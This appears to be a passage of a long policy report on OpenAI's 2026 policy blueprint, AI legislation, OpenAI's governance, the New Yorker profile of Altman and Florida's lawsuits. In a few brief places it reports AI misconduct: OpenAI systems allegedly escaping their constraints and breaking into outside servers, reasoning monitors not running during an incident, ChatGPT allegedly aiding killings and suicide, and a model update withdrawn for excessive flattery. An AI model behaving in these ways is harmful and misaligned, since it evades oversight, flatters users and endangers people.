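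The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that well-funded laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list. If so, the rules would cost OpenAI little, but they could still be useful, because a law requiring current good practice stops companies from abandoning it when competition increases. A more revealing case is a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, which put OpenAI and Google at odds with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. One practical objection to that schedule is that a thorough audit takes months. But OpenAI's own framework calls for a yearly audit, so its disagreement may be more about frequency and cost than principle.

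The bad Bores campaign and the midterms can't fully explain why OpenAI changed course. It published its federal framework in early June, three weeks before the primary and seven weeks before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The company may have decided by then that regulation was coming and that it would do better to help write the rules. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company was also expanding its policy team in September.

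OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules that Congress later turns into a national standard. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts this with the super PAC's push for a federal law that overrides the states. Both approaches could lead to the same federal law. The public would lose little if Congress copied the strongest state laws before overriding them, but if it passed something weaker, OpenAI's support for those laws would have achieved nothing. Legislators should therefore ask the company which state protections it would insist on keeping in a federal bill.

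### OpenAI's own governance

The blueprint recommends that leading AI companies adopt "mission-aligned" governance, for example by becoming public benefit corporations. These are ordinary companies in most respects, but their directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI took this form when it restructured in October 2025, so it would not have to change its corporate form to follow the recommendation. OpenAI's experience is also a test of how well the form works.

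Public benefit corporation status is a weak safeguard on its own. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. That stake would be worth $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has sought. Once a company is listed, the threshold falls to $2 million of stock. A company can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024.

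OpenAI's structure is stronger because the attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded more. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned California in April 2025 to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition advanced "serious misconceptions", but the company eventually accepted 20 conditions. The charity appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the charity's board can halt the release of a model.

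Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by Calvin and other lawyers who had criticized the restructuring, assessed the conditions in September. It rated five as met, eight as presumably met, three as potentially breached, and the remaining four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. "Presumably met" usually means that nothing public suggested otherwise.

There is some evidence that the safety committee does its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that other releases had been delayed because it wanted more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

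But the committee has little independence. Everyone on the charity's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board, so those directors supervise themselves. The conditions required a second director who isn't on the company's board by late October 2026, and as of September OpenAI hadn't named one. The two directors it had added serve on both boards and run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. The review also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

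This structure was supposed to help prevent events like the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, more than three weeks before the company disclosed the attack, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test. They advised that stopping "was not required". The software that monitors models' reasoning wasn't running on those tests. Outsiders don't know whether anybody had told the safety committee about earlier problems. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

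The review also found a gap between OpenAI's promises and its legal duties. OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, commits it to working with outside evaluators. In May 2026, a month after the blueprint called for audits, OpenAI published a narrower document to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code. There, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". This weaker promise is the one with legal force, because California can fine OpenAI for breaking the narrower document.

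A law on mission-aligned governance should therefore specify more than a type of company. It could require that most members of a safety committee are not on the company's board, give the committee its own staff and budget, and make it publish each decision to delay or approve a model once secrecy is no longer needed.

OpenAI hasn't said whether the 5% stake it proposes to give the government for the wealth fund would consist of new shares or existing ones, and the review warns that the stake might come from the charity. In that case, the charity would give up $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation, and OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, every shareholder would be diluted, and the charity would lose only about $10 billion, or 5% of a stake that the review values at close to $200 billion.

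### Comparing proposals with actions

| Proposal | OpenAI's interest | OpenAI's action since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher taxes on capital | Its investors would pay more | Funded research on the tax base; named no rate |
| Public wealth fund | Voters and officials would profit from its success | Discussed giving the government up to 5% of itself |
| Right to AI | More customers, some with public subsidies | Offers public agencies free licenses and discounted usage |
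| Grid expansion | Faster and cheaper power for its data centers | Lists energy among its policy priorities |
| 32-hour week | Other employers would bear most of the cost | Funded no trial among its 14 grants |
| Audits | More public trust, but more outside scrutiny | Backed two California bills; split with Anthropic over Massachusetts |
| Incident reporting | Its rivals would have to disclose failures too | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
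| Mission-aligned governance | Its own structure would become the model | Had not named the second separate director by September |
| Liability (missing from the blueprint) | Fewer lawsuits | Backed a liability shield in Illinois |

The tax proposal goes most clearly against OpenAI's interests, which would normally make it the most credible. But OpenAI loses nothing by offering to pay more tax until there is a bill, and it has done less to advance this proposal than the ones on safety. A committee drafting a capital gains bill could ask the company to support a particular rate in public testimony, and the company's answer would be better evidence of its intentions than the blueprint is.

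## Weighing the April 2026 reports about Altman and ChatGPT

OpenAI published its blueprint on 6 April 2026. The same day, The New Yorker published a long investigation of whether people can trust Sam Altman. On 9 April, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and ChatGPT that later grew into a criminal investigation and a lawsuit.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI timed the blueprint to compete with the profile, but the timing invites suspicion, and the company knew the profile was coming because Altman had talked to its writers during fact-checking. Mother Jones (2026) called the blueprint's proposals "a desperate PR move", but connected them to OpenAI's decision to give its next model only to selected companies at first, rather than to the profile. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

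The episode notes for The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's "unconstrained" relationship with the truth* list a report that a suspect threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and by 14 April Fortune had published a story about a suspect's manifesto. Altman answered the profile in a blog post, according to AI Directory. The attack has no bearing on whether the profile was accurate.

### What the profile rests on

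Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half on the 16,000-word article. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they said they had interviewed more than 100 people and had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of fact-checking. According to Tech Brew, they also had two sets of internal documents: memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he left and co-founded Anthropic.

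One of Sutskever's memos begins with a list of Altman's behavior that he considered a "consistent pattern", starting with "Lying". Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". The board that fired Altman in November 2023, which included Sutskever, said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that he returned within days, after a staff revolt and pressure from backers including Microsoft.

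The memos show what Sutskever and Amodei thought of Altman, but they don't prove that either man was right. Both later founded competing companies, but they wrote these documents while still at OpenAI, so commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for them. Within days of the firing, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. Marantz told WNYC Studios that there was no single smoking gun, only many small incidents that added up. That makes the case hard to summarize and hard to refute, because Altman could explain away any one incident and the others would remain.

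Some of the incidents are trivial. Colleagues recalled Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he was probably joking. More seriously, people told the reporters that he had misled board members and executives about the safety testing a product required. Farrow also described a plan that OpenAI's leaders discussed to have China, Russia and the United States bid against each other for the company's future technology. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI says the plan was one of many ideas it considered for a time, and it never happened.

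The reporters' sources disagree about why Altman behaves this way. An unnamed board member said he combines a strong wish to be liked with "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" about the effects of deceiving people. Sue Yoon, a former board member, said he was no "Machiavellian villain" and that he could convince himself of his own changing sales pitches. Farrow leans toward her view. A legislator doesn't have to choose between these opinions about his character, because a sincere promise from someone who later changes his mind is no safer to rely on than a lie.

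Farrow and Marantz spent months looking into rumors about Altman's private life, found no evidence for the most persistent allegation, and reported that his rivals were spreading such claims. That is a good reason to take the rest of their work seriously. The New Yorker's publisher also has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which gives it little reason to invent a scandal.

### The safety promises

The profile's claims about safety are easier to check than its claims about character. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, meant to stop AI systems much smarter than people from disempowering or destroying humanity. According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it.

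Those percentages may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If its total had since tripled, 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one. That would still be far below 20%, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years.

In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Amodei made this his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. If he was right, OpenAI could no longer keep the promise without Microsoft's permission.

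OpenAI's replies on safety were weak. When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them that his "vibes don't match" much of the traditional thinking about AI safety, but that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Altman has a better defense on the firing itself. A law firm investigated it, and OpenAI said in March 2024 that the firm had attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concern about product safety. OpenAI also said the firm had found that his conduct did not require his removal. But Tech Brew notes that the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders can't see what evidence the lawyers relied on.

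He also disputes the profile's account of how he left Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Farrow and Marantz reported that the firm's partners had pushed him out because they distrusted him, and that its co-founder Paul Graham had told colleagues that Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Altman says he was never fired. Graham also denied removing him over distrust, and Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) quotes Graham's complaint that it is annoying "to read false accounts of my own actions". Graham was there and is speaking on the record, but the reporters drew on other Y Combinator partners and documents from the time, so the public evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

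Altman accepted part of the general criticism. According to Farrow, Altman talked about being a people pleaser, admitted that it had caused problems and said he had changed. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* was more critical, noting that he often couldn't remember events when the reporters confronted him with them.

Farrow and Marantz asked Altman about forecasts that AI would disrupt a great many jobs, and Farrow did not find his answer very deep. In Farrow's loose paraphrase of it, unemployed people would use ChatGPT to start companies, and OpenAI's charity would help too. The blueprint goes much further, but it may reflect the thinking of OpenAI's policy and research teams more than Altman's.

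### Florida's criminal investigation

Uthmeier announced his inquiry in a video on X. WTXL (2026) reprints his accompanying post, which accused OpenAI of activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting". A gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025. eWeek's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* reports that lawyers for a victim's family said the accused man had used ChatGPT before the shooting, and that prosecutors confirmed there were relevant records.

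Reuters' *Florida AG opens probe into OpenAI ahead of potential IPO* (2026) reports that, besides the shooting, Uthmeier mentioned child sexual abuse, encouragement of suicide, and the danger that the Chinese Communist Party could obtain OpenAI's technology. Uthmeier, a Republican, was seeking election that year, which is a reason to look at his evidence more than his announcements.

On 21 April Uthmeier added a criminal investigation, after prosecutors did an initial review of the chat logs. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), he said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT what type of gun to use, what ammunition went with it, and when more people would be on campus. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier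 Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

Uthmeier based the investigation on a Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. But a helper normally has to intend the crime. Prosecutors can't charge a chatbot, so they would have to prove that OpenAI or someone who worked there had that intent, and nothing Uthmeier has published suggests that anyone at the company wanted a shooting.

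His subpoena demanded:

- policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves;
- policies on cooperating with the police and reporting crimes, including any changes;
- organization charts for three dates, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT;
- everything OpenAI had said publicly about the shooting.

These records could show what the company knew about dangerous users and what it did about them. That evidence would be very useful in a civil negligence case, but it would fall far short of showing that the company intended a murder. Uthmeier doesn't appear to have charged OpenAI with a crime by early December 2026.

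### Florida's civil lawsuit

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names Altman personally, along with five OpenAI entities. One is the OpenAI Foundation, so a large judgment could reach the charity that controls the company. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier alleged that OpenAI and Altman had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company and marketed a dangerous product to children. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) lists further allegations, including that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan several killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

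The suit has ten counts and relies mostly on old law, according to PPC Land (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and creating a public nuisance, and claims strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. It wants damages, OpenAI's profits from the conduct, and up to $10,000 for each violation. The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A hundred violations could bring up to $1 million in penalties, the maximum for a single violation of California's law on frontier models. If the court counted 100,000 underage users as one violation each, the penalty could reach $1 billion.

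OpenAI first fought over which court should hear the case. By mid-July it had moved the suit to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon took it on, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports. OpenAI argued that the case was federal because the state had accused it of collecting data from children under 13 in violation of a federal privacy law. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the court disagreed. It held that a claim's reliance on a breach of federal law did not give it jurisdiction over state consumer claims, and that Congress had not replaced state law so completely that only a federal claim could exist. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, but the dispute delayed the state by about two months.

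On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for an emergency order. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* says the order would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. By then his case went well beyond the shooting. Sutton (2026) reports in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that he also cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints and broke into outside servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* his argument that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology.

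The first part of that order overlaps with the blueprint, which also calls for outside checks on the most advanced models. But a county judge is poorly placed to design such a system. The judge would have to decide which models need guardrails and who is qualified to provide them, for a company that does most of its development in California. The ban on minors is closer to ordinary consumer protection, though OpenAI could enforce it only by checking adults' ages too. Neither a ruling on the request nor a settlement of the case appears to have become public by early December.

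### Liability for what a chatbot tells people

OpenAI responded most fully to the shooting in private lawsuits. In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It argued that a chatbot isn't liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. The widow of one victim had told the court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

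The argument about facts has some force. A librarian who tells a visitor which ammunition fits a rifle hasn't helped to commit a murder, even if the visitor later shoots someone. But a librarian who heard the same visitor ask about the gun, the ammunition and the busiest time on campus might well call the police. The strongest case against OpenAI is therefore about the whole conversation and what the company's systems should have noticed in it. ChatGPT's replies matter a great deal here, but the public still hadn't seen them in April, according to eWeek.

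Another federal judge in Florida has already rejected a broad form of the argument about products. In May 2025 she let a mother sue Character.AI, whose chatbot the woman's teenage son had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the harm came from its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies later settled, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

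Her distinction between design and ideas is useful. Altman told Axios in April 2026 that a colleague on the team that decides how ChatGPT feels to talk to had pointed out that close to a billion people were talking to the same "virtual brain", so small changes in its style have an enormous effect. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. A company that can test and reverse a change like that is making design decisions, and courts have long experience judging those.

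How much fault a victim has to prove matters just as much.

| Standard | The developer is liable if | What a victim's lawyer would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal aiding | It intended the crime | Proof that someone at the company wanted an attack |
| Recklessness | It knew of a serious risk and ignored it | An internal warning that managers set aside |
| Negligence | It took less care than a sensible company would | An affordable precaution that it failed to take |
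| Strict product liability | Its product was defective, however careful it had been | A design flaw that contributed to the harm |

The blueprint doesn't address liability. The Illinois liability shield that OpenAI backed in April wouldn't have covered the Florida State shooting, because it applies only to incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries.

Negligence is probably the best liability standard for conversations. Strict liability would compensate more victims, but it could also make developers refuse ordinary questions about guns or medicine. Under negligence, developers must take reasonable precautions, which do not always include calling the police. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in April, according to Reuters. Suppose one in ten million was planning violence, and OpenAI's software caught 81 of those 90 people. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 other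 users, it would flag about 90,000 innocent people every week, and fewer than one in 1,000 of its warnings would be correct.

A law that required every warning to go to the police would overwhelm them with false alarms and expose many private conversations. A better rule would require the developer to have trained staff review the most serious warnings and report only specific, credible threats. California has had a comparable rule for therapists since 1976, when its supreme court decided that they must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

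Congress or a state could combine this duty with two other rules. After a death or serious injury, the developer would have to preserve the relevant chats and give them to a court on request, because a family can't prove negligence without ChatGPT's replies. If an independent auditor had approved the developer's precautions, a jury could count that as evidence of care, but not as a complete defense.

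### Which proposals depend on OpenAI's word

In the Axios interview, Mike Allen asked Altman why people should trust him at the forefront of AI. Altman first objected that AI would not change every aspect of life, because people would still care most about other people. He then said it was "incredibly important" for those who build AI to have high integrity, and that almost everyone in the industry feels the weight of the work. He added that nobody should have to "trust a single person to get every decision right", and that society should decide the rules. Later he described himself as "only one voice inside the company, obviously a big one".

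Altman's statement about integrity is only an assurance, and it doesn't answer the people who worked with him and concluded that he lacked it. He is right about not relying on one person, and that is a good argument for binding law. But he mainly described putting AI in people's hands, and using ChatGPT gives nobody a say over which model OpenAI releases next. The board, which did have that power, fired him in 2023, but he was reinstated within days, partly, Farrow thinks, because the board handled the firing badly.

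The reports are irrelevant to much of the blueprint. A capital gains tax raises the same money whether or not Altman is honest, and a safety net based on government statistics doesn't use OpenAI's data. Even a gift of shares to a public fund requires little trust once the fund owns the shares.

Candor matters a great deal when only OpenAI knows the facts. Outsiders can't tell whether the company has reported a near-miss in its laboratory, what its unreleased models can do, or whether it told its safety committee about a problem. When OpenAI fell short of its pledge of computing power to the superalignment team, outsiders couldn't tell while there was still time to correct it, because the company never published regular figures for the team's share.

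Legislators can fix much of that in the wording of the law. If a developer promises to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety, the law should define the total, set a date, and require the developer to publish the actual share every quarter. Congress could also make the chief executive sign the figures. Since 2002, the heads of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports, and they face up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false one. An executive facing that risk would want to sign the vaguest statement possible, so the law would have to require specific numbers.

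## Getting the proposals enacted

Only Congress could require developers' chief executives to sign such figures nationwide, but much of the blueprint could be adopted without it. The table matches each of the twenty proposals with whoever could adopt most of it soonest.

| Who could act | Proposals | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Tax base, public wealth fund, grid expansion, adaptive safety nets, portable benefits, guardrails for government use | Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, then the president's signature |
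| Federal agencies | AI-first entrepreneurs, scientific discovery, safety systems, containment playbooks, international network | An agency has only the powers and money that Congress gives it |
| States | Human-centered work, auditing regimes, incident reporting | Federal law can override state law |
| Employers and unions | Worker voice, efficiency dividends | No law makes employers share gains, and committees they control can't bargain |
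| OpenAI alone | Right to AI (as free access), AI trust stack, mission-aligned governance, public input | Very little, but a voluntary promise is hard to enforce |

The Senate can pass changes to taxes and spending with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. A higher capital gains tax could pass this way, but AI audits could not, because any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Reconciliation also can't change Social Security, so a transfer to replace its lost payroll taxes would probably need 60 votes. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so Senator Sanders would need a House member to introduce his stock tax.

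Federal agencies could rehearse a containment playbook now, but they would need clearer legal authority to order a shutdown. Interpreting an old law broadly to cover AI has become riskier since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

States can do more than the table shows. Washington State has taxed large capital gains since 2022. Federal overtime law sets only a minimum, so a state could require overtime pay after 32 hours. A 2022 California bill would have required this of companies with more than 500 employees, but it stalled in committee. States can also regulate companies based elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere.

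### Altman's ranking

In the April interview, Mike Allen of Axios asked Altman which part of the blueprint was most doable and which was the moonshot. Altman said energy had the most momentum because politicians wanted to increase supply and keep electricity prices down. He thought privacy rules for AI were also fairly uncontroversial. He called auditing "more complex" and said big changes to the tax system were inside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable ideas, but "near the edges".

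Of the blueprint's proposals, auditing had advanced furthest by December. Illinois had required independent verification of safety disclosures, California's governor had signed two of the four AI bills OpenAI endorsed, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors.

The energy proposals turned out to be harder to enact than Altman expected. Voters want cheaper electricity, but many blame data centers for its price. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in November they passed more than 30 local and state measures restricting data centers. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity. The blueprint's promise that data centers will pay for their own energy is now more likely to win support than its subsidies for faster construction.

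Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has called for new taxes on wealth and data centers, but Congress has not passed any. OpenAI and the White House did discuss the idea of public ownership. However, Altman doesn't seem to have pushed hard for the economic proposals. Axios reported that when he visited Washington in late July, he mainly talked to the administration about what OpenAI's unreleased Astra models could do.

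In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* offered the cynical explanation that AI companies can propose sweeping policies that are unlikely to go anywhere "and still claim they warned Washington". That explanation fits OpenAI's record on taxes better than its record on audits.

### Lehane's plan to start in the states

Chris Lehane told Axios that OpenAI would promote its ideas mainly in the states, where they had a better chance of being enacted, especially in an election year. He argued that politicians, though they say they lead, typically "follow where the voters are" and move quickly once opinion shifts.

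In July Lehane tied this plan to reverse federalism, OpenAI's idea that matching state laws can grow into a national standard. This approach could work even if Congress did nothing, because developers tend to follow the strictest rules everywhere rather than run separate safety programs for states such as California and Illinois. Lehane wanted states to agree on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He asked them to leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts, and warned against "policy creep".

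This approach has worked fairly well for safety rules, but OpenAI has hardly tried it on the economic half of the blueprint. None of the four California bills that Lehane endorsed in September would tax capital, shorten the working week or expand benefits. Endorsing a state capital gains tax would be an easy way for the company to show that it is serious about taxing capital.

Lehane's plan is compatible with preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI companies of hundreds of state bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The company now supports state laws and wants mandatory federal ones, but it still hopes for a single national standard. The super PAC Leading the Future shares that goal but doesn't want to wait for the states to agree.

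States risk having Congress copy their early rules and then stop them from improving those rules. Lehane wrote in September that matching laws shouldn't mean "freezing requirements in place", but in July he had called a House draft that would do roughly that for three years "a productive step forward".

### Failed attempts at preemption

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

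On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't cancel those laws, because a president can't override a state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In the same order, Trump told officials to write recommendations for Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026.

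Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes the four-page framework's call for "a minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "fifty discordant ones". States would keep their laws against fraud, their protections for children and consumers, and their zoning rules, which matter a great deal for data centers. They would lose laws regulating "AI development", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The boundary would be hard to draw. For example, a requirement to test a chatbot before children use it protects consumers but also affects how a company develops the model.

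The White House framework covers seven areas, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*: preemption, children's safety, AI's effects on communities and infrastructure, free speech, intellectual property, innovation and preparing workers. It doesn't cover taxes or public ownership. In *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), EDUCAUSE expected the parts on children and the workforce to move faster than preemption because they appealed to both parties.

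The earlier attempts had offered states almost nothing in return for giving up their laws. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an exchange. Their draft would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text also called for audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers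 of advanced AI.

Audits twice a year would be a gain, since neither California nor New York requires any. But states would give up their power to respond for three years, and AI could change enormously in that time. A better exchange would override state rules only where Congress had replaced them with federal rules that were at least as strong.

By September, Senate negotiators were offering more safeguards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"). The draft would still override state AI laws.

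Congress doesn't appear to have passed any of these versions by early December, so the state laws still stand. Rijo (2026) judges in *Democrats win Congress* that the midterms closed the Republican route to preemption for at least two years. The elections didn't rule out a bipartisan deal.

### What voters support

Most American voters want the government to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% said very urgent. Most also put the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

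Public ownership is also surprisingly popular. Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults from 18 to 29 June about requiring AI companies to transfer stock to a public fund, the idea behind Sanders's bill. Gizmodo reports that 69% were in favor, and that when the question named Sanders, support was still 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. But few people have thought about how taking half of a company's stock would affect investment or pension funds that own its shares, and a campaign against the bill would focus on those effects.

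Support for an AI tax depends on what it pays for. In July, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 74% of voters would tax AI companies to fund training for displaced workers, 70% to fund larger unemployment benefits, and only 59% to fund a universal basic income. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, a national survey from the same month, found that 65% thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate. In most groups the first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. That is close to a basic income, so people may like the payment better than the name "universal basic income".

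These questions mostly offer a benefit at somebody else's expense. An April poll reported by Gizmodo made people choose between the government helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving American technology companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world, even if they eliminated jobs. Nearly 60% chose helping workers, including 67% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 50% of Trump's. That majority is much smaller than the one the Fox poll found for urgent regulation, although the two questions aren't directly comparable.

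The largest survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), asked about 79 policies. CSAIP, a group that works on sharing AI's economic gains, published it in August. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it. Majorities still supported 61 of the 79 policies. Job and training policies had the most support, while taxes and public ownership had less.

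CSAIP's figures also suggest that bills might win more support if they don't mention AI. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. So did 30 of the 31 that didn't mention it, if CSAIP counted majorities the same way for both groups. The policies differed in other ways, so the word "AI" may not explain the gap. But a bill to improve unemployment insurance for everyone would probably need less explaining than one only for people who lost their jobs to AI, and workers wouldn't have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

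### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table lists federal bills that include an idea from the blueprint.

| Idea | Bill | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Sen. Sanders | Introduced in June |
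| National rules for frontier models | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Introduced in the House |
| Containment | AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu and Moran | Introduced in July |
| Automatic safety net | Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act | Sens. Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet | Introduced in the Senate |
| 32-hour week | Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act | Sen. Sanders | 2024 bill expired in January 2025 |

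Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Among the sponsors, Wyden is then in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, which handles both taxes and unemployment insurance, and Sanders is in line to chair the committee that handles labor law.

### What the midterms changed

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next morning, with votes still being counted, Hashim thought they could end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. NBC had projected up to 244 House seats.

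From January, Democrats can hold hearings and reject nominees without the president's agreement. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) notes that controlling the committees also gives them subpoena power. OpenAI refused to give two House Democrats the logs of its July security incident, but a committee's subpoena would be much harder to refuse. Committees could also demand the unpublished rules for the government's reviews of new models.

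To pass a law with 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and Trump could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If everyone voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and between 29 and 46 House Republicans, depending on which projection was right.

The blueprint's taxes, its federal wealth fund and any compulsory national audits need Trump to sign the legislation or leave it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session. He has made conflicting statements about regulating AI. In September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according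 to Bloomberg.

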